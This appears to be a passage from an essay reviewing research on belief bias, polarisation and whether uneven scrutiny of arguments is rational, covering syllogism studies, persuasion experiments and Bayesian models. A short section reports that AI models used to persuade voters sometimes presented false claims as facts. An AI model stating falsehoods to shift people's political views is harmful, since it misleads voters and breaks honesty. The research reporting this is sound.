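The results on political syllogisms point to a change in how readily people accept arguments, but psychologists who studied belief bias long thought that the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones changed as well. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard as the classic source. It found that people accept most arguments whose conclusions they agree with, valid or not. When they disagree with the conclusion, they reject more arguments and distinguish better between valid and invalid ones. If that is right, extra scrutiny does find real errors.

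Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) cast doubt on this apparent improvement, arguing that it could be an artefact of comparing percentages directly. They proposed using signal detection theory instead, as Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) describe in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*.

1. Each argument gives the reader an impression of how strong it is. These impressions vary, but valid arguments seem stronger on average than invalid ones.
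2. The reader has a threshold and accepts any argument whose impression exceeds it.
3. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions that valid and invalid arguments give, measured in standard deviations. Acceptance depends on where the threshold is.

Keller and colleagues used neutral syllogisms, some with obviously true conclusions, such as that all steel hammers are hard, and others with obviously false ones, such as that all steel hammers are soft. In the third study, participants accepted 92% of valid arguments and 60% of invalid ones when the conclusion was true, a difference of 32 points. When it was false, they accepted 74% and 33%, a difference of 41 points, so they seem to have reasoned better about the false conclusions.

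But if impressions of validity follow a bell curve with the same spread for valid and invalid arguments, the average impressions of the two are about 1.15 standard deviations apart when the conclusion is true and 1.08 when it is false. On that assumption, participants told valid from invalid arguments about equally well in both cases, and had a lower threshold for accepting true conclusions. The gap in percentage points is smaller for true conclusions because participants already accepted 92% of the valid arguments, so being more lenient mostly meant accepting more invalid ones. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and researchers disagree about whether the bell-curve assumption is right, but it shows that the same data can support opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

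One way to avoid the problem is to have people choose between arguments instead of accepting or rejecting each one. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms side by side and had to choose the valid one, so even someone inclined to accept everything had to reject one. The first two experiments produced no evidence of belief bias. This supports the view that belief mainly affects how willing people are to accept an argument, but people usually read one argument at a time, which is a different task from comparing two.

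Other work suggests that believability sometimes changes how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde used signal detection methods and found that the believability of a conclusion affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. They also report that time and cognitive ability play a part. Perhaps an unbelievable conclusion makes some people think harder, which helps only when the problem is difficult enough to need the extra thought and they are able to solve it.

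Even if belief affects only acceptance, it could do so in two ways, as *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* explains. People may set a lower threshold for believable conclusions, or believable arguments may seem stronger to them. A reader trying to be fair could in principle notice that she has two thresholds and use the same one for both sides, but that would not be enough if arguments she agrees with seem stronger to her. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, favoured the threshold explanation.

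Experiments outside formal logic also have mixed results. The medical studies by Ditto and colleagues suggest that bad news makes people better at telling strong evidence from weak. Kunda and Sherman's caffeine experiment suggests that only how readily people accept evidence changes, and Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues found no sign that people got better at telling strong political arguments from weak ones.

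Studies that use syllogisms may also underestimate the benefits of scrutiny. A syllogism's validity does not depend on facts, so the memory search in Edwards and Smith's model cannot help a reader and may distract her. With an ordinary argument about the death penalty, remembering how often murderers reoffend could reveal a weakness. The evidence suggests that dislike reliably makes people stricter but only sometimes makes their judgments more accurate.

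### Missed flaws and spurious objections

A biased reader can make two kinds of error. She can miss a real flaw in an argument she likes, as when an opponent of abortion accepts Judge Wilson's reasoning. She can also reject a sound argument she dislikes because of a mistaken objection, as when an opponent of abortion insists that the argument about mibs is invalid.

In Keller and colleagues' third study, people with strong political views accepted more invalid arguments for their own side and rejected more valid arguments for the other. Very liberal participants rejected 13% of the valid arguments they agreed with and very conservative participants rejected 9%, but both groups rejected 26% of the valid arguments they disagreed with.

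People also missed many flaws in arguments they disliked. Both groups accepted between 40% and 50% of invalid arguments for the other side, even though they judged that side's arguments more strictly.

People can scrutinise their own side too little while rarely rejecting sound arguments they dislike. In their last study, Keller and colleagues tested 95 German university students, nearly all environmentalists, on arguments about the environment. The students accepted 92% of valid arguments for environmentalist conclusions and 89% of valid arguments against them, so they hardly ever rejected a sound argument because they disliked it. But they accepted 52% of invalid environmentalist arguments and only 35% of invalid anti-environmentalist ones. The students' main problem was insufficient scrutiny of their own side. However, the study had too few anti-environmentalists for a comparison, so the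 flaws in the anti-environmentalist arguments may simply have been easier to see.

In a debate between two AI systems, a judge who already believes the false answer could both miss a flaw in the dishonest case and raise a spurious objection to the honest one.

It is harder to say how common spurious objections are in everyday argument. In one of Gampa and colleagues' syllogisms, all dangerous drugs should be illegal, marijuana is a dangerous drug, and therefore marijuana should be illegal. The argument is valid, so a participant who rejected it made a mistake. But someone who rejects it over dinner because she doesn't think marijuana is dangerous is reasonably objecting to a premise. Everyday arguments also give people more chances to make poor objections, since nearly every study has some limitation that a critic can mention whether or not it affects the result. To measure this, researchers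 could have independent judges grade the objections that readers write about arguments on both sides, rather than only count them.

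## Do people still change their minds?

Someone can object to an argument and still be partly persuaded by it. Suppose an opponent of the death penalty reads a study which finds that executions deter murder. She reads it slowly, criticises its choice of states and rates it two out of seven. She may still become a little less sure that executions have no effect, because the fault she found explains only part of the result. Her view may also stay the same, or she may become more opposed to the death penalty, which political scientists call backlash or backfire. Her reading time, objections and rating don't show which of these happened, because none of them measures her view of the death penalty afterwards.

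### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues asked students how far the two studies had changed their views, and each camp reported moving further in its own direction. This is hard to answer accurately, because a student has to remember what she thought before reading the studies and work out how much of the difference is due to them. If she can't, she may answer an easier question, such as whether the study was any good. A student who has just written an essay criticising the study supporting deterrence might then report that it pushed her further against capital punishment, even if her view hasn't changed.

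The alternative to asking people how their attitude changed is to ask for their attitude on the same scale before and after they read, and subtract. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, compared the two methods in four studies with essays on two controversial issues. On capital punishment, participants reported that they had polarised, especially if their attitudes were extreme to begin with, but before-and-after measurements showed no polarisation. On affirmative action, participants did not even report polarising.

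Participants in these studies showed a substantial prior belief effect, and the more biased their ratings were, the more change they tended to report. We would expect this if people partly base their reports of change on what they thought of the essays. The reports were still somewhat informative, because people who said they had become less extreme later wrote relatively weak essays on the issue. However, those who said they had become more extreme did not write especially strong ones.

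Before-and-after measurements can mislead too. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, which found polarisation to be real but infrequent, separates two changes that look alike in an average: moving from a moderate view to an extreme one, and forming a moderate view after having none. Only the first is polarisation in the usual sense. Kuhn and Lao also presented data suggesting that people's attitudes changed because they were thinking about the issue, not because they had seen new evidence. If so, someone who spends an hour on capital punishment may leave with a firmer view whatever she reads, and researchers can isolate the effect of the evidence only by comparing her with people who read something else, or nothing.

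### Experiments with comparison groups

Guess and Coppock define the effect of information on a person as the difference between the attitude she would express after seeing it and the attitude she would express if she had not. Backlash is an effect in the opposite direction to the one the information supports. Nobody can observe both attitudes in the same person, so Guess and Coppock assigned information at random and compared group averages, separately for people who had supported the policy in an earlier survey and people who had opposed it. If a group's average moves against the information, some of its members must have backlashed, but a minority may still have done so when the average moves with it.

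They ran three experiments:

- **Gun control.** In June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs from a fictitious study suggesting that gun control worked, graphs suggesting that it didn't, or nothing.
- **Minimum wage.** 1,169 people recruited online watched two videos, which were both for raising the minimum wage, both against it, one of each, or about neutral legal details.
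- **Capital punishment.** 686 people recruited online read two reports modelled on those of 1979. Each report found that the death penalty reduces crime, that it increases crime, or that there is no clear pattern.

The counts for the last two experiments are the corrected ones from the paper's *Errata*.

The table shows how far each kind of information moved each group, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and party. A plus means a move towards the policy and a minus means a move away from it. An asterisk marks p below 0.05. The gun control figures are changes in the proportion who supported stricter laws, compared with people who saw nothing. The minimum wage figures compare watching two videos on the same side with watching one on each side. The capital punishment figures are for each additional report on one side.

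| | Supporters, congenial information | Supporters, uncongenial information | Opponents, congenial information | Opponents, uncongenial information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter gun laws (proportion in favour) | +0.01 | −0.07* | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Preferred minimum wage (dollars) | +1.40* | −1.70* | −0.70* | +0.60 |
| Raising the minimum wage (1 to 7) | +0.35* | −0.48* | −0.13 | +0.77* |
| Capital punishment (1 to 7) | +0.01 | −0.33* | −0.04 | +0.07 |
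| Belief that it reduces crime (1 to 7) | +0.12 | −0.36* | −0.20* | +0.31* |

Every figure in the table has the sign we would expect from the information. Guess and Coppock also combined four questions about specific gun policies into one measure, which barely moved in either group. It produced the only one of the 24 estimates with the wrong sign, and that estimate was tiny and not statistically significant. They calculated that 23 of 24 estimates would almost never have the right sign by chance. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the same people answered several of the questions, but no group showed a statistically significant backlash on any measure. Guess and Coppock also found none when they divided people by how extreme their attitudes were or how important they considered the issue.

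#### Polarisation without backlash

Opposed groups can move apart without any backlash. Suppose a study finding that the death penalty deters crime moves its supporters half a point further in favour, and a study finding that it doesn't moves them only a fifth of a point back, because they scrutinise it harder. Supporters who read both end up 0.3 points more in favour. If opponents do the reverse, the two groups move apart, even though each study moved everyone in the direction of its findings. Disconfirmation bias would most naturally cause this kind of polarisation, so showing that nobody moves the wrong way doesn't rule out the bias.

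In eight of the ten comparisons in the table, uncongenial information had a larger effect than congenial information. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support the idea that people take in only what suits them. Uncongenial information may have had more effect because people had little room to move further towards their own side. Supporters of capital punishment averaged almost six on the seven-point scale after mixed evidence, and opponents averaged less than two. People may also have heard their own side's evidence before, and so learned more from the other side's.

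The group that read one report on each side comes closest to repeating the 1979 experiment. Compared with people who read two inconclusive reports, supporters in this group believed slightly more in deterrence, as polarisation would predict. Opponents also believed in it more, by about 0.3 points, whereas polarisation predicts that they would believe in it less.

One result from the minimum wage experiment points the other way. Among people who saw a video on each side, both with an older presenter, opinions were more spread out than among people who saw the neutral videos. Polarisation would have this effect, but it could also occur if everyone moved in the right direction and some moved much further than others. The experiment doesn't show which happened.

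### Persuasion in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019; published in revised form in 2022), Coppock argues that these results are typical. He claims that when people who disagree about a policy receive the same information, their opinions move in the same direction and by about the same amount. On a graph, the two groups' average opinions form parallel lines that are far apart.

One of his examples is an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. Some participants read a 1,000-word newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul proposing a flat income tax of 14.5%, and the others read no article. Everyone then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among those who had not read the article, Republicans were more favourable than Democrats by more than one point in a sample of about 1,000 Americans recruited online, and by about 2.5 points in a second sample of policy professionals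 such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. In both samples, the article raised support among Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, between half a point and a full point.

Effects are usually smaller than this. Coppock puts the typical effect of an opinion piece, a video or a summary of a scientific finding at around five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. After ten days, a third to a half of it remains. In a later draft of the book, he draws on 23 survey experiments, some of them his own. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential election on 34,000 people and also found small effects, which did not depend much on viewers' party.

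Different groups' opinions often move in parallel over time as well. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 demographic groups for which the Pew Research Center published figures. It rose by 2.1 percentage points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. Abortion is a clear exception. Democrats and Republicans held nearly identical average views in the 1970s and 1980s but have since moved apart. Coppock points out that this divergence doesn't necessarily mean anyone reacted against an argument. People may have changed party to match their views on abortion, and the two parties may have heard different arguments. Polls taken over time can't distinguish these explanations, so he relies on experiments.

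If persuasion does run in parallel, the same evidence will shift both camps without bringing them closer together. If a good study moves supporters and opponents of the death penalty five points in the same direction, they remain as far apart as before. Someone who judged the study by whether it settled the disagreement would wrongly conclude that it had persuaded no one.

### Why biased ratings don't prevent persuasion

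Coppock uses an imagined dinner to show how dislike and persuasion can go together. A progressive listens to her uncle argue for a wall on the Mexican border. She is furious, and her liking for him falls from 90 out of 100 to 8. Her support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25, because he has mentioned some threats she hadn't considered. Her support for the wall itself falls from 2 to 1. Coppock attributes this small backlash to her associating the wall with people like her uncle, not to his arguments.

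The students in Michigan could have moved towards the conclusion of an argument they disliked even if they rated it half as strong as one they liked. Edwards and Smith did not ask for the students' attitudes again afterwards, so we don't know whether this happened.

Parallel persuasion does not rule out that scrutiny makes arguments less persuasive, however. Coppock says that his experiments show whether information changes attitudes but not how, and almost none of them measure reading times or objections. A reader who objects to an argument she dislikes might have moved further towards it if she had not objected. Comparing her with readers in the other camp doesn't show how much further, because they started with different beliefs and had probably heard different arguments.

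Small effects also make it easy to miss resistance. Coppock gives the example of an argument that moves Democrats three percentage points and Republicans five. He considers such differences rarely important in politics, but if Democrats move less because they resist the argument, their resistance has removed 40% of its effect on them. Many experiments are too small to detect a difference of this size. There is therefore strong evidence that uneven scrutiny does not usually prevent persuasion, but much weaker evidence on whether it reduces persuasion.

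### The case for resistance

Taber and Lodge's study is the main reason to take polarisation seriously. Unlike Lord and colleagues, they measured students' attitudes before and after the tasks. They report that attitudes became more extreme, especially among students who began with the strongest attitudes and knew most about politics.

Parallel persuasion alone could produce this result in the task where students chose what to read. A student who opens six arguments from her own side and two from the other will end up more extreme if every argument moves her equally. In the rating task, everyone read four arguments on each side, so choice can't explain polarisation there, and uneven scrutiny is a natural explanation. But Taber and Lodge had no group that read nothing, and Kuhn and Lao's results suggest that some of the students may have hardened their views simply by thinking about gun control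 or affirmative action for an hour.

Other researchers have reported backlash in experiments with comparison groups. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2008) gave American undergraduates mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, for example one implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions included a correction, which often failed to reduce the false belief among students whose politics inclined them towards it, and in several cases strengthened it. Nyhan and Reifler also cite a study by Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz, in which white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty after learning that courts discriminate against black people when applying it.

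The backfire effect has not held up well. According to Guess and Coppock, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of Nyhan and Reifler's experiment on a range of issues and found a backfire effect in only one. Nyhan has since endorsed Coppock's book, writing that it overturns "decades of conventional wisdom". A result on vaccines has held up better. In two studies, correcting myths about vaccines lowered the intention to vaccinate among people already wary of them. Someone can presumably accept a correction and still look for another reason not to act on it.

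In these experiments, participants read or watched what the researchers gave them, usually in a neutral format, but in ordinary life many people avoid political information altogether. Guess and Coppock suggest, but did not test, that evidence might drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other, because people there may distrust anything the other side tells them.

### Conversations with AI systems

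People can get replies to their objections in a conversation but not when reading a written argument, and recent experiments have used AI systems to provide those replies. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue against the theory. A control group discussed something unrelated with the model.

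Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. It also appeared among people who said the theory was important to how they saw the world, whom we would expect to scrutinise hostile evidence hard. This may be because the model could answer each person's own reasons, which an article written for everyone can't do. But most participants still believed the theory to some degree, so the conversations weakened beliefs more often than they overturned them.

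Elections are a harder test in one respect, because voters have usually already heard a lot about the main candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, the models moved people who opposed the candidate by around ten points. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, but some of the claims they presented as facts were false.

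## Is uneven scrutiny irrational?

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder, and then hears of a study that finds it does. It helps to work out what she should believe if she doesn't check the study before asking whether she should check it more carefully than one that agreed with her.

Bayes' rule is the standard guide to how evidence should change a belief. Suppose a reader gives a claim odds of 9 to 1 before seeing new evidence. She multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

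### Less trust in the claim and in the study

Assume 70% of studies on this question are reliable, and that a reliable study gets the right answer nine times out of ten. The other 30% are no more accurate than a coin toss. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 situations like hers. She is right about deterrence in 900 of them and wrong in 100.

| | Study finds deterrence | Study finds none |
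|---|---|---|
| She is right, reliable study | 63 | 567 |
| She is right, unreliable study | 135 | 135 |
| She is wrong, reliable study | 63 | 7 |
| She is wrong, unreliable study | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 276 | 724 |

The study found deterrence, so she is in one of the 276 situations in the first column. She is right in 198 of them (72%), and the study is reliable in 126 (46%). Her confidence in her view should therefore fall from 90% to 72%, and her trust in the study from 70% to 46%. Both fall because the conflict could mean that she is wrong or that the study is.

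If the same study had found no deterrence, her confidence should have risen to 97% and her trust in the study to 79%. She would then trust identical methods much more when the result matches what she already believes, although she has no preference for either result and has checked nothing. This prior belief effect involves no error. That does not fully excuse the students in Michigan, because Edwards and Smith had asked them to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise.

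By this calculation, mixed evidence should not make her more confident. If she hears of one study on each side, the two likelihood ratios cancel and her confidence in her view of the death penalty returns to exactly 90%, whichever study came first. She still puts more trust in the study that supports her view, at 76% against 37%.

To end up above 90%, she would have to count her prior belief twice. Suppose she lowers her trust in the unwelcome study to 46% because it conflicts with her view. If she then works out how far the study should move her as though she had trusted it only 46% before seeing its result, her confidence falls to 81% instead of 72%. If she also counts her prior belief twice for the congenial study, she ends at 95% after reading both. Someone who started at 10% and made the same mistake would end at 5%, so the double counting polarises the two readers.

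### When polarisation needs no mistake

People can also polarise without double counting evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They reach different conclusions because they disagree about who is playing white.

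Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs apart, assuming the two agree on how the relevant facts are connected and differ only in how likely they think some of them are. If everything they disagree about affects the evidence only through the hypothesis, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions, either apart or towards each other, only if they disagree about another factor that affects the evidence, such as which chess player has the white pieces. Many psychologists had assumed that moving apart is always irrational but that moving closer is sometimes rational. In this analysis, any arrangement of facts that allows one also allows the other.

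They applied this to the 1979 capital punishment experiment by supposing that each student might have believed that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most experts disagreed with him. A student like this who thinks the death penalty deters crime learns little from a study against deterrence, because he expected biased researchers to produce one. A study that supports his view impresses him, because the researchers presumably found it despite their own beliefs.

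To see how large the effect could be, suppose a study finds deterrence 90% of the time if deterrence is real and the researchers believe in it, 50% of the time if only one of these is true, and 10% of the time if neither is. A supporter who is 90% sure that deterrence is real, and certain that researchers doubt it, becomes 96% sure after reading one study that finds deterrence and one that doesn't. An opponent who is 10% sure that it is real, and certain that researchers believe in it, becomes only 4% sure after reading the same two studies.

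The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If both readers think that researchers share their view, the supporter falls from 90% to 76% and the opponent rises from 10% to 24%. The assumption also fits the students in the 1979 study poorly, because Lord and colleagues chose people who said that the relevant research supported their position. Someone could believe this and still think that most researchers disagree with them, but that would be unusual.

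In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2009) found in simulations that polarisation was "relatively common" among the Bayesian models they considered. *Rational Irrationality* describes similar models of beliefs about climate change. These models show that polarisation is possible without irrationality, but not that a particular group of readers reasoned this way. They also involve no extra checking of unwelcome evidence. A reader could polarise like this after spending the same time on each study, so polarisation alone is poor evidence of uneven scrutiny.

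### Is it worth checking only what one doubts?

Edwards and Smith defended uneven checking on the grounds that checking takes effort. They treated a reader as choosing between accepting an argument roughly at face value and doing the mental work of looking for a fallacy. She gains by judging the argument correctly and loses by judging it wrongly, and the effort of checking is a smaller loss. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if a fallacy is fairly likely. She has reason to suspect one when the conclusion seems improbable to her, but little reason to look otherwise.

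In the table, 150 of the 276 unwelcome studies are unreliable (54%), compared with 150 of the 724 welcome ones (21%). If she has ten minutes to look for faults in one study, she is more than twice as likely to be checking a faulty one if it is unwelcome.

Edwards and Smith added that scientists do the same. A social psychologist whose experiment fails to show a well-established effect will spend a long time working out what went wrong, but if the effect appears, they will probably accept the result and start on the next study.

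The defence of uneven scrutiny overlooks that a reader who thinks a study is probably wrong can lower her trust in it and move on, without accepting or refuting it. Checking is useful only if what she finds could change what she thinks or does, so someone who is 75% sure has more reason to check than someone who is 99.9% sure and would keep her view either way. The defence also doesn't explain why people with strong feelings should be stricter with one side. They may have more to lose from being wrong, but that is an equally good reason to check the arguments they like.

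This defence of uneven scrutiny also works better for facts than for policies. A reader who thinks it improbable that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to suspect a fallacy in an argument that it does. But whether the death penalty should be abolished depends partly on what a person values, so it is less clear what it would mean to find that conclusion improbable and suspect the argument for that reason.

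Edwards and Smith noted that the defence of uneven scrutiny assumes people acquired their prior beliefs rationally, and they doubted this for issues such as abortion and gay rights. They also pointed out that repeating an objection, as some of their students did, does not give a person more objections to a conclusion.

### Reasonable beliefs from lopsided searches

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly separates the question of how long to spend on an argument from the question of what to believe afterwards. Practical concerns, such as having a plane to catch, can affect how long a reader should spend, but not what she should believe, which depends on her evidence.

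Kelly starts with a reader he considers plainly unreasonable. This reader believes that the death penalty deters murder, infers that any evidence against deterrence must be misleading, and ignores it for that reason. But new evidence may remove the reader's justification for the belief, and with it the justification for ignoring the evidence.

A milder version, which Kelly attributes to Lord and colleagues, gives unwelcome studies less weight but not zero, provided that the reader had good grounds for his view. Kelly objects that the reader's conclusion would then depend on which study he happened to read first. The double counter from the earlier example has this problem. If she starts out 50% sure that there is no deterrence and reads the study finding deterrence first, she ends up 43% sure. If she reads the other study first, she ends up 57% sure. Under Bayes' rule she would end at 50%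 either way.

Readers in the experiments, however, examined unwelcome evidence more closely instead of ignoring it, and Kelly thinks this matters a great deal. He imagines Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, hearing Socrates argue that the soul is immortal, which Cebes firmly disbelieves. In one case, Cebes reasons that because the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. In the other, his disbelief makes him examine the argument so carefully that he finds a subtle shift in the meaning of a word. The second Cebes can give this flaw as his reason for rejecting the argument. His disbelief explains why he found the flaw, but it isn't his reason for thinking it is a flaw.

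Kelly argues that a real flaw in an argument counts against it even if the person who found it was looking because they wanted the argument to fail. The philosopher Robert Nozick, for example, admitted that he looked for flaws in arguments against free will because he wanted people to have it. Any real flaw he found would be just as damaging as if someone who hoped to disprove free will had found it. Occasionally, it may even be reasonable to reject an argument before finding its flaw. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that motion is impossible, and his contemporaries were entitled to reject his arguments before anyone could explain what was wrong with them.

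#### Different evidence from the same studies

Some criticisms of a study offer another explanation for its result. Suppose state A has the death penalty, neighbouring state B does not, and A has a lower murder rate. A reader who believes in deterrence accepts the death penalty as the explanation and looks no further. A reader who doubts deterrence looks for alternatives and may find a good one, perhaps that A has fewer large cities. If she does, she should give the murder rates less weight as evidence for deterrence than the first reader does.

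Kelly concludes that two readers of the same data can end up with different evidence, because a person's total evidence also includes the explanations she is aware of. Their beliefs can therefore move further apart while both readers remain reasonable. This also answers the objection about order, since the order in which people read studies affects which explanations they think of, and therefore what evidence they have.

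Kelly's defence covers only people who find real flaws or plausible alternatives. The experiments on logic showed that people also reject valid arguments because they dislike the conclusion, and the defence does not justify this.

Even a reader whose objections are all valid can get a misleading picture. Suppose she reads ten studies on each side of a question, and four on each side have a serious flaw. She checks only the studies that oppose her view and catches three of the four flawed ones. She then counts ten studies for her view and seven against, although the sound ones are split six to six.

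Kelly accepts that this is a problem for anyone who knows about the bias. He compares it to hearing about a man called Leopold from someone who passes on only bad news about him. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you learn how your informant selects the news, but not to keep the same opinion afterwards. Kelly finds uneven checking a less clear case, because the reader has done the selecting herself, even if she didn't know it. But he is definite that readers who know about the bias should be less confident of beliefs that have probably benefited from it.

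In the example, the correction is fairly easy. If she assumes that both sides' studies are flawed equally often and that her checks miss about one flaw in four, she can estimate, without reading another paper, that each side has six sound studies.

### Drifting on purpose

Once a reader makes Kelly's correction, searching for flaws on one side only should not favour her view on average. Suppose the unwelcome study has lowered her confidence to 72%, and that a careful check would expose 60% of unreliable studies and never wrongly condemn a reliable one. In 90 of her 276 situations she finds a flaw, and her confidence should return to 90%. In the other 186 she finds none, and her confidence should fall to 63%, because a study that has survived a search for flaws is stronger evidence than one that nobody has examined. Averaged over all 276 situations, her confidence is still 72%, the same as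 before she looked.

In general, standard Bayesian reasoners can't expect a search to shift their beliefs in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have shifted them already. Yet people often can predict such shifts. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst uses the example of G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Cohen had no opinion on a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language, but he knew that most students at Oxford accepted it and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could guess what he would come to think in either place.

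Jern and colleagues solved a different problem. In their analysis, two readers' views can move apart after a particular study, but neither reader can expect beforehand to move in a particular direction. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that many rational models of polarisation do not explain how people can predict which way their views will move.

#### The word search

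Dorst thinks predictable drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure how to respond to it. In his example, someone has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P?A?ET can be completed to make an English word. If she thinks of "planet", she knows that it can, but if she thinks of nothing, she can't tell whether there is no word or she is missing an obvious one.

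A coin toss decides whether she gets a string with a solution, so she starts at 50%. Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one. A standard Bayesian goes to 100% if she finds it and to one third if she doesn't, and these average out at 50%. Dorst adds that a string with a solution may look faintly like a word even to someone who can't complete it. She should then go up to two thirds when there is a word that she has missed, and down to one third when there is none, although she can never be sure which of these responses is the right one. Her average is now about 58%:

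(¼ × 1) + (¼ × ⅔) + (½ × ⅓) = 7/12

This reader is never less accurate than the standard Bayesian and is sometimes more accurate, because she picks up a real hint. But her confidence that there is a word rises on average. If she repeats the task many times, forgetting the strings but keeping her opinions, she can predict that she will become almost certain that more than half of the coins came up heads. Yet she knows at the start that this is only about 50% likely.

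Dorst tested the effect on people by giving one group a solvable string when a coin landed heads and another group a solvable string when it landed tails. After four tosses each, the first group put the average chance of heads at 57.7% and the second at 36.3%. Other participants drew marbles from urns, which gave them evidence that was sometimes weak but never unclear, and their estimates diverged much less. So uncertainty about how to read evidence seems to make people's opinions diverge, though the experiment can't show that they were being rational.

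#### From words to flaws

Looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a word, in that a reader who finds one knows what to think, while a reader who doesn't may wonder whether she missed it. Dorst also argues that people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their own views, because they learn how to answer critics of a view as they become convinced of it. If so, a reader who has ten minutes and cares only about accuracy will often do best to use them on the argument she dislikes. In his simulations, two groups of agents always chose the check they expected to make them most accurate, and their opinions still drifted steadily apart because each group was better at finding flaws in one side's arguments.

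He concedes that if the reader were choosing a policy for her whole life, she would expect checking both sides evenly to make her more accurate. Each uneven check is a good idea when she makes it, but together they lead her away from the truth. He compares this to other cases in which a series of sensible steps takes a person somewhere she didn't want to go.

I think this concession is the weakest point in the case for uneven scrutiny as a habit. A person who knows how the series ends has a reason to commit to a rule, just as someone who knows that one more drink always seems reasonable may set a limit in advance.

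Dorst's reader also resists correcting herself, and this is hard to accept. After 100 tosses, she believes about 58 came up heads, which is what she expected to believe if the true number was 50. It seems obvious that she should lower her estimate to 50. Dorst replies that the reader doesn't know which of her 100 opinions to lower, and that lowering any one of them would probably make it less accurate. But she can distrust the total without knowing where the errors are, as a shopkeeper can when his till is always slightly over.

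Finally, Dorst's argument works only if people are better at finding flaws in arguments they dislike, and the experiments on logic problems suggest that they only sometimes are. When dislike only makes people stricter, the extra scrutiny is not especially likely to make them more accurate, and the argument fails.

### Can experiments tell a motive from a belief?

Under Bayes' rule, how far a reader trusts a study can depend on her beliefs but not on her wishes. Someone who merely hopes that coffee is harmless has no more reason to doubt a study that finds it harmful than someone who never drinks it. Whether uneven scrutiny is irrational therefore depends partly on whether it comes from a belief or a wish.

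In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that the most common designs for studying politically motivated reasoning cannot separate the effects of political motives from those of prior beliefs. When an experimenter reverses a study's result for half the readers and changes nothing else, any gap in the ratings appears to come from a motive, but the reversal also changes how well the result fits what readers already believed.

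But the reader in the first example would show the same gap. Her trust in the study was 79% when it agreed with her and 46% when it didn't, only because she thought one result was more probable than the other. Experimenters can randomly assign which result people read, but not whether they already believe that the death penalty deters murder. People with different political allegiances differ in their beliefs as well as their wishes, so comparing supporters with opponents mixes up the effects of the two.

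Reading times do not solve this problem, because a reader with no preference about which conclusion is true might still spend longer on one she found improbable. Asking people what they think of the policy and adjusting for their answers is not enough either. In the example, the reader's trust in the study depended on how sure she was about deterrence and how many studies she thought were reliable, and asking whether she supports the death penalty measures neither.

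Researchers can do better by assigning what participants want to be true, as Kunda and Klein did in their history quiz, but this is harder with abortion or gun control. Even a perfect measure of prior beliefs would not rule out the influence of wishes, because a person may have acquired her beliefs through years of wishful reasoning. She could then respond to a new study exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still reach a conclusion influenced by what she wanted to be true.

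Some signs of bias are hard to explain by a reader's prior beliefs alone. A reader who searches an unwelcome study for flaws, finds none, and becomes more confident in her original view has misread the result of her search. So has a reader who stops at the first objection that suits her without asking whether it is sound.

### A defensible way to check unevenly

A reader who wants to spend more time on some arguments than on others should choose them by how improbable their conclusions are, given what she knows, not by how much she dislikes those conclusions. Improbable conclusions are often the ones she dislikes, but not always. If an opponent of the death penalty reads that abolishing it would halve the murder rate within a year, she should be as suspicious as she would be of an equally extreme claim on the other side.

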